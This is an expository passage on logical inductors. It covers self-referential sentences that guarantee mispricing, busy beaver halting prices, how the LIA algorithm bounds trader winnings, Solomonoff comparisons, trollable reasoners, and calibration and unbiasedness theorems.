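To build χ, give every sentence and formula a code number. Let B(x) be the formula "sentence number x costs less than 50 cents on the day g assigns to it". Let C(y) be the formula "B holds for the sentence we get by putting y in the blank of formula number y". Let c be the code number of C, and let χ be C(c), the sentence we get by putting c in the blank of C. By the definition of C, χ is true exactly when B holds for that sentence, which is χ itself. So χ is true exactly when it costs less than 50 cents on the day g assigns to it.

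Although χ refers to itself, it is decidable. We can compute g(χ), run the inductor up to that day and read off the price of χ, and Γ can prove the result of this finite calculation. If the price is 30 cents, χ is true and the error is 0.7. If it is 80 cents, χ is false and the error is 0.8. At exactly 50 cents, χ is false and the error is 0.5. Whatever the price, the error on the deadline day is at least 0.5.

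This version of χ guarantees an error on only one day, but a small change guarantees errors on at least half of the days up to g(χ). Let χ instead be true exactly when its price is below 50 cents on at least half of those days. If χ is true, the error is more than 1/2 on each day the price is below 50 cents. If χ is false, the price is 50 cents or more on over half of the days, and the error is at least 1/2 on each of them.

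The rule g can assign day 10^100 to every sentence. Every logical inductor over a theory like PA therefore has a decidable sentence on which its error is at least 1/2 on at least half of the first 10^100 days. The sentence is only slightly longer than a description of the inductor. This result applies to LIA's own prices, whereas in the previous section we had to replace an inductor's prices with zeros to make it wrong for that long.

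The same construction cannot guarantee an error above 1/2. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we set all its prices on day 10 to 1/2. If the deadline for every sentence is day 10, this modified inductor's error at the deadline is exactly 1/2 for every decidable sentence.

The sentence χ also illustrates inseparability. Suppose we try to separate theorems from refutable sentences by answering "yes" whenever the price of φ on day g(φ) is at least 50 cents. This test gives the wrong answer for the first version of χ, which we can write down once we have the program for g. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) gives the provable and refutable sentences of PA as an example of an effectively inseparable pair. Roughly, this means that a computer can produce a counterexample to any proposed test.

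Garrabrant and colleagues use sentences of nearly the same form when they discuss how much an inductor's prices reflect its own later prices. Their φ_n is true exactly when its price on some later day f(n) is below 50 cents. They use it to study combinations such as "φ_n is true and costs at least 50 cents on day f(n)". This combination is contradictory, so its price tends to 0. The conclusion about deadlines follows from the two cases above alone.

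An inductor misprices χ because χ is about that inductor's own prices, so a different inductor may price it correctly. A forum post, *the set of logical inductors is not convex*, considers a list of decidable sentences whose prices tend to 50 cents in one inductor, although a slow program can work out which are true. The post builds a second inductor in the same way as LIA but gives the traders enough time to run that program. On day n, the second inductor prices the nth sentence almost correctly. But it makes the same kind of error as the first on a sentence like χ about its own prices.

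Averaging the two inductors' prices would halve the first one's errors on this list, but the averaged market would not be a logical inductor. Its prices would be near 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones, so a trader could buy the true ones and sell the false ones, gaining about 25 cents each time.

Nobody studies χ for its own sake, and the argument doesn't show that an inductor would misprice any particular conjecture of interest to mathematicians for a long time. The price of χ still converges to the correct value, as does the price of any decidable sentence.

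### Errors close to 1

Larger errors appear in a list of self-referential sentences. For a fixed fraction p between 0 and 1, let χ_n be true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim will be false if you become confident in it and true if you come to doubt it.

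Let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n, P_n(χ_n), is below p. "Logical Induction" proves that P_n(χ_n) → p, a theorem it calls Paradox Resistance. If the price were below p by more than some fixed ε > 0 on infinitely many days, χ_n would be true on those days, and a trader could keep buying shares for less than p that eventually pay $1. If the price were above p by more than ε infinitely often, χ_n would be false on those days, and a trader could keep selling shares that turn out to be worthless. Neither strategy works close to p, because traders must respond continuously to prices.

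The size of the error depends on p. At p = 0.5, the price tends to 50 cents, so the error tends to 0.5 whether or not χ_n is true. At p = 0.9, the price may be just below 90 cents, in which case χ_n is true and the error is about 0.1. Otherwise the price is at least 90 cents, χ_n is false, and the error is at least 0.9.

Another of their theorems, Recurring Unbiasedness, implies that the share of true sentences on the list keeps returning to near the average price. At those times, about nine in ten of the sentences for p = 0.9 are true, which gives the averages below.

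| p | Error when χ_n is true | Error when χ_n is false | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| 0.9 | about 0.1 | about 0.9 | about 0.18 |
| 0.99 | about 0.01 | about 0.99 | about 0.02 |

Raising p above 0.5 makes the average error smaller but the worst errors larger. These worst errors occur infinitely often, because if only finitely many sentences on the list for p = 0.99 were false, the share of true sentences would tend to 1 and could not keep returning to 0.99.

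These errors can also last a long time. Let ψ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on a later day f(n) is below 0.99. The function f can grow very fast, as long as computing f(n) takes time polynomial in f(n). For example, f(n) could be a tower of n tens, which is 10 for n = 1, 10^10 for n = 2 and 10^(10^10) for n = 3.

By the same reasoning as before, the price of ψ_n on day f(n) tends to 99 cents. The price must also be close to 99 cents on all the days from n to f(n). If it kept dropping to 95 cents on some of those days, a trader could buy then and sell on day f(n) for about 99 cents. If it kept rising well above 99 cents, a trader could sell then and buy back on day f(n).

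Infinitely many of the sentences ψ_n are false, again by Recurring Unbiasedness. For all but finitely many of these, the error is above 0.98 on every day from n to f(n). Every computable function stays below some f of the permitted kind, and ψ_n is not much longer than the number n. Given any computable deadline, we can therefore choose f so that, for large n, day f(n) comes after the deadline for ψ_n. So no computable deadline guarantees even an error below 0.98.

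A price of 99 cents for ψ_n is still reasonable, because only about one in a hundred of these sentences is false and no fast trader can profit by guessing which.

### Programs that take a very long time to halt

The busy beaver problem shows how quickly running times can grow without any self-reference. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table with one rule for each combination of state and symbol. Let S(k) be the longest running time among machines with k states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a blank tape.

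Each S(k) is finite, but the sequence outgrows every computable function. If a computable function b(k) were always at least S(k), we could run any k-state machine for b(k) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt, so we could solve the halting problem.

The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the online community that works on the problem, gives S(5) = 47,176,870, which researchers proved in 2024. The exact value of S(6) is unknown. In 1964, the best lower bound was 436. By 2022, it was a tower of more than 15 tens, which would have more digits than there are atoms in the universe, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explained. A contributor known as mxdys broke that record in June 2025, and then again nine days later. The bound from the second record, which still stood in November 2026, is

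S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10.

Here 10↑↑m means a tower of m tens, and a fractional m gives a value between those of two whole towers. So we start with a tower of about eight tens, build a second tower with as many tens as the first tower's value, and then build a third from the second in the same way.

A logical inductor can reach an accurate price for the claim that a machine halts long before a step-by-step run would end, because the deductive process may find a short proof. Nobody ran the record machine step by step. Researchers study such machines with programs that prove general rules about a machine's behavior and then apply each rule to skip huge numbers of steps. These proofs are short enough for people to find, so the deductive process can reach them too. But shortcuts cannot help with every machine. If PA proves only true statements, no computable function of k bounds the length of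 the shortest proofs that the halting k-state machines halt, since checking all proofs up to that length would again solve the halting problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about how a logical inductor prices statements about halting. Two of them are cases of provability induction. If a computer can quickly write out a list of machines that all halt, the price of "the nth machine halts" on day n tends to $1, however long the machines run. If the listed machines provably never halt, the price tends to $0.

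The third theorem covers machines that never halt, including those that Γ cannot prove never halt. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "the nth machine halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0. Each of these sentences can be refuted by running the machine for f(n) steps and can be written down without computing f(n), so the theorem follows from provability induction. Here f(n) can again be a tower of n tens.

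For example, the bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 372-state machine that never halts, though PA can neither prove nor refute this. In a logical inductor over PA, the price of "this machine halts" converges to a value above 0. But the day-n price of "this machine halts within 10↑↑n steps" (a power tower of n tens) tends to 0 as n grows.

A machine that takes a very long time to halt can look until then like one that never halts. Suppose a list contains many machines that are still running after any test a fast trader could carry out. One in a hundred of them halts within f(n) steps, and no fast strategy can pick out which. On day n, the inductor will then assign a probability of about 0.01 to "the nth machine halts within f(n) steps". This probability is accurate for the list as a whole, but it is off by about 0.99 for each machine that does halt in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues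 write that an inductor puts non-halting machines in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some slow ones that do halt. For each slow machine, the error disappears at some point after the deductive process establishes that it halts.

On October 30, 2026, researchers still had 608 six-state machines to settle, counting equivalent machines once. The best known, Antihydra, halts only if a number that changes by a simple arithmetic rule eventually meets a certain condition. This problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, but nobody has proved it.

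For another of these machines, the bbchallenge wiki gives a 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of repeating a pattern forever. An inductor that priced "this machine halts" at 40 cents would have an error of 0.6 if the machine halts and 0.4 if it doesn't. The theorems on deadlines don't predict how long such a price would last, because they only rule out a method that works for all sentences.

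## How many errors the standard algorithm can make

No program can work out in advance, for every theorem, when a logical inductor's price will become accurate. But LIA, the algorithm from 2016, limits how much money each trader can ever win from it. This also limits how many of LIA's errors a trader can profit from, but not how long the errors last.

### How LIA sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues built LIA from three parts. Each day, TradingFirm combines the orders of many traders into one order, and Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose. MarketMaker then finds prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing.

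TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit. On day n, the program in the kth pair runs until it finishes or reaches its time limit. If it produces a valid set of orders by then, those are trader k's orders for the day. Otherwise trader k does nothing. The list therefore contains every efficiently computable trader and no others.

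Each trader has one copy for every whole-dollar budget b. TradingFirm multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by the weight 2^(−k−b). For example, trader 20's copy with a budget of $1 has a weight of 2^(−21), so when it orders one share, the combined order includes 1/2,097,152 of a share. All the weights add up to 1.

Budgeter keeps a copy with a budget of b dollars from losing more than b dollars in any plausible world. Suppose a copy with a budget of $5 has lost $3 in some plausible world, and its next order could lose another $8 there. Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter of its size, so that it can lose only $2, and blocks all of the copy's later trades. A copy whose losses always stay below its budget trades as it would without Budgeter.

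LIA needs many budgets because a successful trader may have large potential losses before it starts to profit. In the earlier example, a trader bought "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day and was down $49.50 in the worst plausible world before the proof arrived. Its copy with a $50 budget keeps trading long enough to make a profit, but the copies with smaller budgets do not.

MarketMaker receives the combined order, which depends continuously on the day's prices. For any set of prices, we can calculate a new set by raising each sentence's price by the number of shares the order would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this calculation leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined order buys a sentence only if it costs $1 and sells one only if it costs $0, and neither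 kind of trade can make a profit.

Suppose the combined order is for 0.6 − p shares of φ when the price of φ is p. At 20 cents it buys 0.4 shares, which raises the price to 60 cents. At 60 cents it buys nothing, so the price stays there. If the order instead buys a tenth of a share at any price, the only price that stays unchanged is $1.

A computer may not be able to write down these prices exactly. MarketMaker therefore tries one table of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. These gains total at most $1 over all days. If an efficient trader exploited LIA, one of its copies would gain without limit, and so would the mixture, because the other copies' weighted losses are limited. Since the mixture never gains more than $1, no efficient trader exploits LIA.

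### Why early prices can be far off

LIA assigns a price of 0 to every sentence that appears in none of the day's orders. Only traders 1 to n take part on day n, and each trader's orders contain finitely many sentences. If neither φ nor "not φ" appears in any order, both have a price of 0, and LIA has an error of 1 on whichever is true. This can happen even when the deductive process has already proved φ.

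Trader k does nothing before day k, so only finitely many traders are active each day. The delay doesn't affect the proof that LIA is a logical inductor, because skipping finitely many days of trading changes a trader's winnings by only a limited amount. But if the only trader that would correct an error is trader 1,000, the error can last until at least day 1,000.

On early days, MarketMaker also lets the mixture gain a lot compared with the traders' weights. Suppose trader 20 is the only one that mentions φ, and it orders one share at any price. Its copies have a combined weight of 2^(−20), so at a price of p they add 2^(−20) × (1 − p) dollars to the mixture's gains if φ is true. On day 20, the mixture may gain up to 2^(−20) dollars, so MarketMaker can set any price for φ, even 0. If the trader places its first order on day 24 instead, the limit is 2^(−24) dollars, so the price must be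 at least 15/16 of a dollar.

A trader's position on the list therefore matters a lot. If the list orders programs by length, a program 1,000 bits long comes after more than 10^300 shorter ones, so it does nothing before day 10^300. Whoever sets up LIA can put useful traders first instead, but only finitely many can come early.

### A limit on what each trader can win

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three lemmas about LIA's parts that together imply a limit on each trader's winnings, although they don't state the limit themselves.

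The lemma about MarketMaker implies that the mixture gains at most $1 in total. By the lemma about Budgeter, a copy with budget b loses at most b dollars. The lemma about TradingFirm combines such losses across the mixture. If every copy lost its whole budget, the weighted losses would add up to

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = $2.

Now suppose that trader k's copy with budget b gains G dollars in some plausible world. This adds 2^(−k−b) × G dollars to the mixture's winnings, and the other copies subtract at most $2. The total can't exceed $1, so

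G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b).

If the trader earns at least ε dollars from each error it bets on, it can profit from at most 3 × 2^(k+b)/ε errors.

The trader from the proof of provability induction buys underpriced theorems and holds at most one unsettled share at a time. It can never lose as much as $1, so a budget of $1 is enough. If it is number 20 on the list and buys a share whenever the next theorem costs 90 cents or less, it can win at most $6,291,456 (3 × 2^21) from LIA. Each purchase earns at least 10 cents, so it can make at most 62,914,560 purchases.

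This limit doesn't hold for every logical inductor. A trader can win about 10^100 dollars from the one in the earlier example, whose prices are all 0 until day 10^100.

The limit also doubles each time k increases by 1, so for the 1,000-bit program above, the limit has more than 10^299 digits. The proof would still work if trader k's weight shrank in proportion to 1/k² rather than 2^(−k). The limit would then grow with the square of k, and for trader 20 it would be about 34,000 purchases.

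### Why a limit on bets is not a limit on days

The trader has to wait for a proof before it can use its money again. Suppose the deductive process proves the nth theorem on a list on day 2^n, and LIA prices that theorem at 90 cents or less on day n. Trader 20 can't buy anything before day 20, when it buys the 20th theorem. The proof arrives on day 2^20, which is day 1,048,576. The trader then buys the 1,048,576th theorem, whose proof arrives on day 2^1,048,576, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Its fourth purchase is on day 2^(2^1,048,576). The trader can make up to 62,914,560 purchases, with the gaps growing in this way, before LIA has to raise its prices.

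Most of the errors happen while the trader's money is tied up. LIA can misprice every theorem whose turn comes between day 1,048,576 and day 2^1,048,576 without losing anything to this trader. The figure of 62,914,560 therefore limits only the errors the trader bets on, not all of LIA's errors. Splitting the money among several theorems doesn't help much. At 90 cents a share, a trader that can lose at most $1 can hold a total of only about 1.1 shares in theorems that might all still turn out false, and it can't buy more until one of them is proved.

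*A Difficulty with Density Zero Exploration*, a forum post, explains why such delays don't matter for most of the theorems about logical inductors. The proofs assume that a mistake keeps recurring forever, so a trader can take a very long time to profit from it. The argument can fail if opportunities to exploit the mistake become rarer and feedback is slow. A trader that bets without waiting for results can then lose without limit, and one that waits may win only a bounded amount.

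Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader would profit sooner. A trader can do this by betting more as its capital grows. Suppose it starts on day 20 with its budget of $1 and always buys as many shares as it has dollars. At 90 cents or less per share, it keeps at least a tenth of its capital in reserve, and each correct bet increases its capital by at least 10%. Because 1.1^165 is more than 6.7 million, the trader would pass its limit after 165 bets, so LIA can offer it at most 164 such bets.

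This is a large improvement in the number of bets, but the bets can still take an extremely long time. If proofs arrive on day 2^n, the 164th bet falls on a day whose number is a tower of 163 twos with a 20 on top.

### Errors after a proof, and swings in one price

Once the deductive process has proved φ, a share of φ is worth $1 in every plausible world, so a trader that buys one for 90 cents gains 10 cents immediately. If trader 20 does this every day, the same limit allows at most 62,914,560 days on which LIA prices φ at 90 cents or less after its proof.

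The trader can do much better by placing larger orders, because it takes no risk. Suppose it buys 2^n shares on day n whenever φ costs 90 cents or less, and fewer as the price gets closer to $1. If φ cost 90 cents or less on day 26, the trader would earn at least 0.1 × 2^26 dollars, or about $6.7 million, which is more than it can ever win. LIA therefore prices φ above 90 cents on day 26 and every later day on which the proof is available.

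One trader can place these orders for every proved sentence at once if the deductive process is simple enough, for instance if it checks one candidate proof a day. If that trader is number k on the list, then after day k + 6 at the latest, LIA never has an error of 0.1 or more on a sentence that has already been proved (one in D_n). Errors on theorems not yet proved have no such deadline.

The limit on winnings also restricts how often the price of a single sentence can swing. The trader from the proof that prices converge buys when a price is low and sells when it is high. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it starts buying just below 45 cents and holds a full share by 40 cents. It starts selling just above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60 cents. Each time the price goes from 40 cents or less to 60 cents or more, the trader earns at least 10 cents.

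If this is trader 20, the price can make at most 62,914,560 such swings from day 20 on. If the trader increases its orders as its capital grows, the limit is again 164. The trader never has to wait for a proof, but there is no limit on how long the price can stay at 40 cents before it rises again.

| Error | When the trader gets its money back | Limit with one-share orders | Limit with growing orders |
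|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem costs 90 cents or less before its proof | When the proof arrives | 62,914,560 bets | 164 bets |
| A price goes from 40 cents or less to 60 cents or more | When the price rises | 62,914,560 swings | 164 swings |
| A proved sentence costs 90 cents or less | At once | 62,914,560 days | No such days after day 25 |

These figures all assume that the trader is number 20 on the list and has a budget of $1. The program for the trader that bets on swings must also specify the sentence it trades. Longer sentences need longer programs, which tend to come later on the list, so for any given number of swings, the argument covers only finitely many sentences.

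### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction has a similar guarantee. A Solomonoff predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and gives a probability for each next digit. It combines the predictions of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it predicts at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error.

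The constant comes from the weight of the program that produces the sequence. If that weight is 2^(−20), the probability that the predictor gives to the whole sequence never falls below 2^(−20), because the program predicts every digit correctly. This probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the individual digits. Each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times.

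In 1978, Solomonoff published a more general theorem that covers sequences with random digits. Over the whole infinite sequence, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is at most (ln 2)/2 times the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a 20-bit program, this bound is about 6.9.

Solomonoff's theorem doesn't limit when the errors occur either. A short program can print zeros until position 10^(10^10) and ones from then on. After so many zeros, the predictor wrongly expects another zero with near certainty.

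The number of errors in this example grows with the logarithm of 1/weight, as it does for an LIA trader that reinvests its winnings. A Solomonoff predictor reinvests automatically, because a program's share of the total weight grows each time it predicts better than the others. The main difference is that the predictor receives the correct digit after each prediction and can learn from it before making the next one, while LIA may have to price a vast number of theorems before it receives a proof of the first.

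### Choosing the order of the proofs

The order in which proofs arrive can also affect what a reasoner believes in the meantime. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a forum post by Abram Demski, proves that for a large class of reasoners, someone who chooses the order can push a belief up or down at will using only correct proofs.

The simplest version of the theorem is about a reasoner whose probabilities are computable and respect the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner gives every theorem of PA a probability above 0, and updates by Bayes' rule on each theorem it sees proved. Demski credits the proof mainly to Garrabrant.

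If this reasoner gives φ a probability strictly between 0 and 1, then there is a theorem B whose probability given φ is at most 50%. If there were no such theorem, we could separate theorems from refutable sentences by checking whether their probability given φ was above 50%. This is impossible because the two sets are computably inseparable.

The troll, as Demski calls the person choosing the proofs, now proves "φ implies B" to the reasoner. This is a theorem because B is one. It rules out the cases in which φ is true and B is false, which made up at least half of the probability of φ, but none of the cases in which φ is false. The odds of φ therefore fall by at least half.

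If the reasoner starts at even odds, ten such proofs reduce the probability of φ to below 0.1%. The troll can raise it again by using the same method on "not φ", and can keep going back and forth until φ is proved or disproved. If φ is independent, this can go on forever. If φ is a theorem, the reasoner can be almost certain that φ is false until the troll reveals a proof of φ.

Something similar can happen to people. The proof of the Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that learning this may reduce a person's confidence in the axiom.

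A follow-up post, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy. A proof doesn't have to cut the odds in half, so a troll with less computing power can use theorems with smaller effects. Demski was less worried about trolls than about reasoners that mislead themselves by looking at proofs in an unfortunate order. One suggestion was that a reasoner should consider how the proofs were selected. If you know someone is showing you only the blue balls from a pit, you shouldn't conclude that most of the balls are blue.

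Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a Bayesian reasoner, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the problem. The reasoner uses a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. It assumes that sentences are drawn from μ one at a time, and that any sentence that contradicts earlier ones by elementary logic is skipped. When it sees a proof of a sentence, it updates on the sentence having been drawn next, not just on its being true.

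While φ is undecided, nature could draw φ or "not φ" next, so the probability of φ stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not φ). If μ gives φ 1% and "not φ" 2%, no choice of proofs can push the reasoner's probability for φ below 1% or above 98% during that time. Eisenstat also proved that the probabilities converge to limits that depend only on which sentences nature eventually reveals, not on their order.

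These bounds are weak for most sentences. Because the probabilities in μ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 1% or more. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a version of the argument in drawings, pointed out that a troll can move the probability of nearly all the others almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Another asked whether such beliefs carry any information before a proof is found. A third replied that they still follow from a probability distribution over possible sets of truths, and that they eventually settle.

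LIA is not a Bayesian reasoner of this kind, and its prices converge for every deductive process. The limit on its price swings is also the same whatever order the proofs arrive in, because the trader that bets on swings uses only prices. If that trader is number 20, even a troll that sees all of LIA's prices and chooses each day's proofs in response can cause at most 164 swings between 40 and 60 cents.

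The troll can still keep LIA wrong about a theorem for a long time by holding back the theorem's proof. The limit on swings doesn't prevent this, because a price that stays at 10 cents until the proof arrives doesn't swing.

### A single important question

All these limits apply to recurring errors. Someone who cares about only one sentence needs to know whether a rich trader could keep its price wrong once and accept the loss.

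*Market Logic I*, a forum post about a simplified market of this type, gives an example of how wealth affects prices. Alice wants to spend 70 cents on a share, and Bob wants to bet 30 cents against it. The price is 70 cents, which equals the buyer's fraction of the total money. Alice buys one share and Bob sells one. His 30 cents and the 70 cents he receives cover the dollar he may owe. The post adds that a sufficiently wealthy trader can hold a price fixed by betting against anything that would move it.

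Suppose instead that Alice has 1 cent, Bob has $1,000, and the sentence is a theorem. Bob can hold the price at 1 cent by risking 99 cents. The error is 0.99, and it lasts until the proof arrives, which may take any length of time. Bob then loses his 99 cents to Alice, who now has $1. Doing the same with a second theorem requires Bob to risk $99, and when he loses that, Alice has $100. A third would require $9,900, and Bob has only about $900 left, so he can cause only two such errors, however long each one lasts.

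LIA's construction allows traders like Bob. The list contains every efficient trader, so for any successful trader it also contains one that trades identically except that it bets most of its money against φ. Until that bet, the two have identical records, so there is no evidence for preferring one to the other. The list also contains a third trader that bets most of its money on φ. Which of them has more influence on the price of φ depends on their weights, and therefore on the order of the list. Money moves to the traders that were right when the proof of φ arrives, but by then LIA's estimate for φ is no longer needed.

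LIA won't necessarily be wrong about φ. A trader with such an exception built in usually needs a longer program, so it tends to have a lower weight than the original, and traders with real evidence about φ may outbid it. But the limit on winnings doesn't guarantee anything about a single bet. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that LIA has no obvious way to focus its effort on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

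*Density Zero Exploration*, a post that presents an idea of Garrabrant's, discusses a closely related problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor to predict the results of its possible actions. A rich, malicious trader bets that a good action would turn out badly, and the agent avoids the action because of the resulting price. Since the agent never takes the action, nobody finds out what it would have led to, and the trader never has to pay.

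The usual remedy is for the agent to explore, which means sometimes taking an action regardless of its predictions. Suppose it explores with probability 1/n on step n. The probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so a trader that bets against good actions on every step eventually loses all its money. But the most important decisions might come on steps 2, 4, 8, 16, …, where the exploration probabilities add up to only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A rich enough trader can block the good action on every one of those steps and expect to lose only a finite amount.

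The post proposes exploring more often on sparse sets of steps. On every infinite set of steps that a computer can list quickly, the agent explores often enough that the exploration probabilities also add up to infinity, while the overall rate of exploration still tends to 0. *A Difficulty with Density Zero Exploration* objects that this may not work when the results of exploration arrive slowly, because the traders that should correct the price can't collect their winnings fast enough. Even without delays, this fix protects only infinite sets of decisions. On any single step, a trader that blocks the good action risks only a finite amount, however often the agent explores.

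## Calibration over many statements

No guarantee so far limits how long a logical inductor can be wrong about a single chosen sentence. Logical inductors do better on long lists of sentences, because a trader can bet repeatedly against an error that shows up in the average. An inductor's prices can match how often sentences of a certain kind are true even when the prices can't be used to identify the true ones.

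A reasoner is calibrated if, among the sentences to which it gives a probability near p, the fraction that are true is about p. If it gives 1,000 sentences a probability of 30% and 800 of them are true, it is badly calibrated.

### Two theorems with a weak clause

Take an efficiently computable list of decidable sentences and note the price of the nth sentence on day n. Pick out the sentences that cost between, say, 75 and 85 cents, and keep track of the fraction that are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about this fraction, Recurring Calibration, for any price range that keeps occurring forever. If the fraction settles down to a limit, the limit lies in the price range. If it never settles, the theorem guarantees only a limit point in the range, which is a value that the fraction comes back to infinitely often, as closely as you like. Between these visits the fraction can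 be anywhere. (Sentences near the edges of the range count only in part, because traders can't respond to a sharp cutoff.)

Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner has priced 100 sentences at 80 cents and only 60 were true. It can fix its record by finding 100 sentences it is sure are true and pricing those at 80 cents too. Now 160 of the 200 sentences are true, or 80%. But the first hundred were overpriced by 20 cents on average and the second hundred underpriced by 20 cents, so a trader that can tell the two groups apart profits by selling the first and buying the second.

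Unbiasedness is a stricter requirement that rules this out. Give each sentence a weight w_n between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it counts fully and 0 that we ignore it. The weights may depend on the prices so far, as long as a computer can work them out quickly and they vary continuously with the prices. They must also add up to infinity. The bias after n sentences is the weighted average of price minus truth value:

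Bias_n = [w_1(P_1(φ_1) − v(φ_1)) + … + w_n(P_n(φ_n) − v(φ_n))] / (w_1 + … + w_n).

Recurring Unbiasedness is the theorem that 0 is a limit point of the bias for every such weighting, so if the bias converges, it converges to 0. A reasoner that kept faking its record as above would violate this condition, because weights that pick out only the sure sentences would give a steady bias of −0.2.

The proof shows why the theorem guarantees only that 0 is a limit point of the bias. Suppose the bias eventually stayed below −2ε, so that the sentences were underpriced on average. For any late day k, a trader could start on that day, buy a small fraction of a share of every sentence in proportion to its weight, and stop after buying one share in total. The fractions are so small, and the run therefore so long, that the sentences before day k hardly affect the average, and the trader earns at least ε.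 Many such runs together would exploit the market. So the bias can't stay below any fixed negative number, and by the same argument with selling, it can't stay above any fixed positive one. If it keeps moving from one side of 0 to the other, it has to pass close to 0 on the way, because each new sentence changes the average less than the last. The argument doesn't limit how far the bias swings in between.

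### A correct price with a terrible record

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example, called "clusters", where the swings never die down. The list consists of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences, and so on. Every sentence in the kth block is equivalent to "digit number Ack(k,k) of π is even", where Ack is the Ackermann function, so the sentences in a block are either all true or all false. For a reasoner that can't predict these digits, the right price for each sentence is 50 cents.

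Each block holds about 90% of all the sentences up to its end. The table covers one possible sequence of digits. Its last column gives a trader's total profit, once the answers are known, from buying one share of every sentence at 50 cents.

| Block | Sentences | Truth value | Fraction true so far | Trader's profit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 100% | +$0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | false | 9.1% | −$4.50 |
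| 3 | 100 | true | 91.0% | +$45.50 |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 99.1% | +$545.50 |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 9.9% | −$4,454.50 |

A reasoner that prices every sentence at 50 cents seems far too cautious after the fourth block and far too confident after the fifth. The fraction of true sentences matches that price only briefly, when it crosses one half. For example, exactly 1,101 of the first 2,202 sentences are true, and then the fraction keeps falling. These crossings are enough to satisfy Recurring Unbiasedness.

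No reasoner that doesn't know the digits can keep a better record. Whatever its average price in a block, its bias at the end of the block differs by about 0.9 between the two possible truth values. At least one of the two biases is therefore 0.45 or more away from zero, and the reasoner can't know which one to avoid.

The trader in the table doesn't exploit the market, because its losses have no limit. It could limit them by buying less in the larger blocks, but then it would be making fair bets on something like a coin toss and would gain nothing on average.

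A trader could exploit a constant price of 60 cents by selling one share, waiting until the digit is known, and then selling a share of a sentence in some later block. About half of these sentences are true, so the trader pays out 50 cents per share on average and keeps 10. Yet an average that counts all sentences equally hardly distinguishes a price of 60 cents from one of 50. The fraction of true sentences swings between 10% and 90% and passes 60% as often as 50%, so any constant price between 10 and 90 cents has a bias of 0 infinitely often. Weights that pick one sentence from each block reveal the error. If half the digits are even in the long run, the bias at 60 cents under these weights converges to 0.1, which contradicts Recurring Unbiasedness.

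Another way to deal with correlated sentences is to use conditional probabilities. Given that the first sentence of a block is true, the reasoner should be nearly certain of the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues decided against this approach because we usually want the probability of the sentence itself. Recovering it would mean adding up a term for every combination of truth values of the earlier sentences. For the 31st sentence there are more than a billion combinations, and small errors in that many terms would make the total useless.

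### When answers arrive before the next prediction

The bias does converge to 0 on sentences that are far enough apart on the list. Let f(1), f(2), f(3), … be increasing positions on the list, and suppose a computer can work out whether sentence number f(n) is true in time proportional to f(n + 1), so that each answer is available before the next prediction is due. The bias over these positions then converges to 0 for any weights of the kind described above that are zero at all other positions. This theorem is called Unbiasedness from Feedback.

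Such positions can be very sparse. If settling the nth sentence takes 2ⁿ steps, we can use positions 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about an average that also includes all the sentences in between.

The trader in the proof stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth on each chosen sentence and sells when the next one comes up. By then the answer is easy to compute, so the price is close to 0 or 1. Because the trader never bets more than a fraction of its wealth, it can't lose more than the dollar it starts with. If the bias fell below −3ε infinitely often, the logarithm of its wealth at those times would be at least ε² times the total weight so far, minus a constant. The wealth might shrink when the bias reversed, but its peaks would have no upper limit, which is enough for exploitation. On the clusters list, this strategy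 fails if the trader bets on every sentence, because it has to place a whole block of bets before it can adjust the size of any of them.

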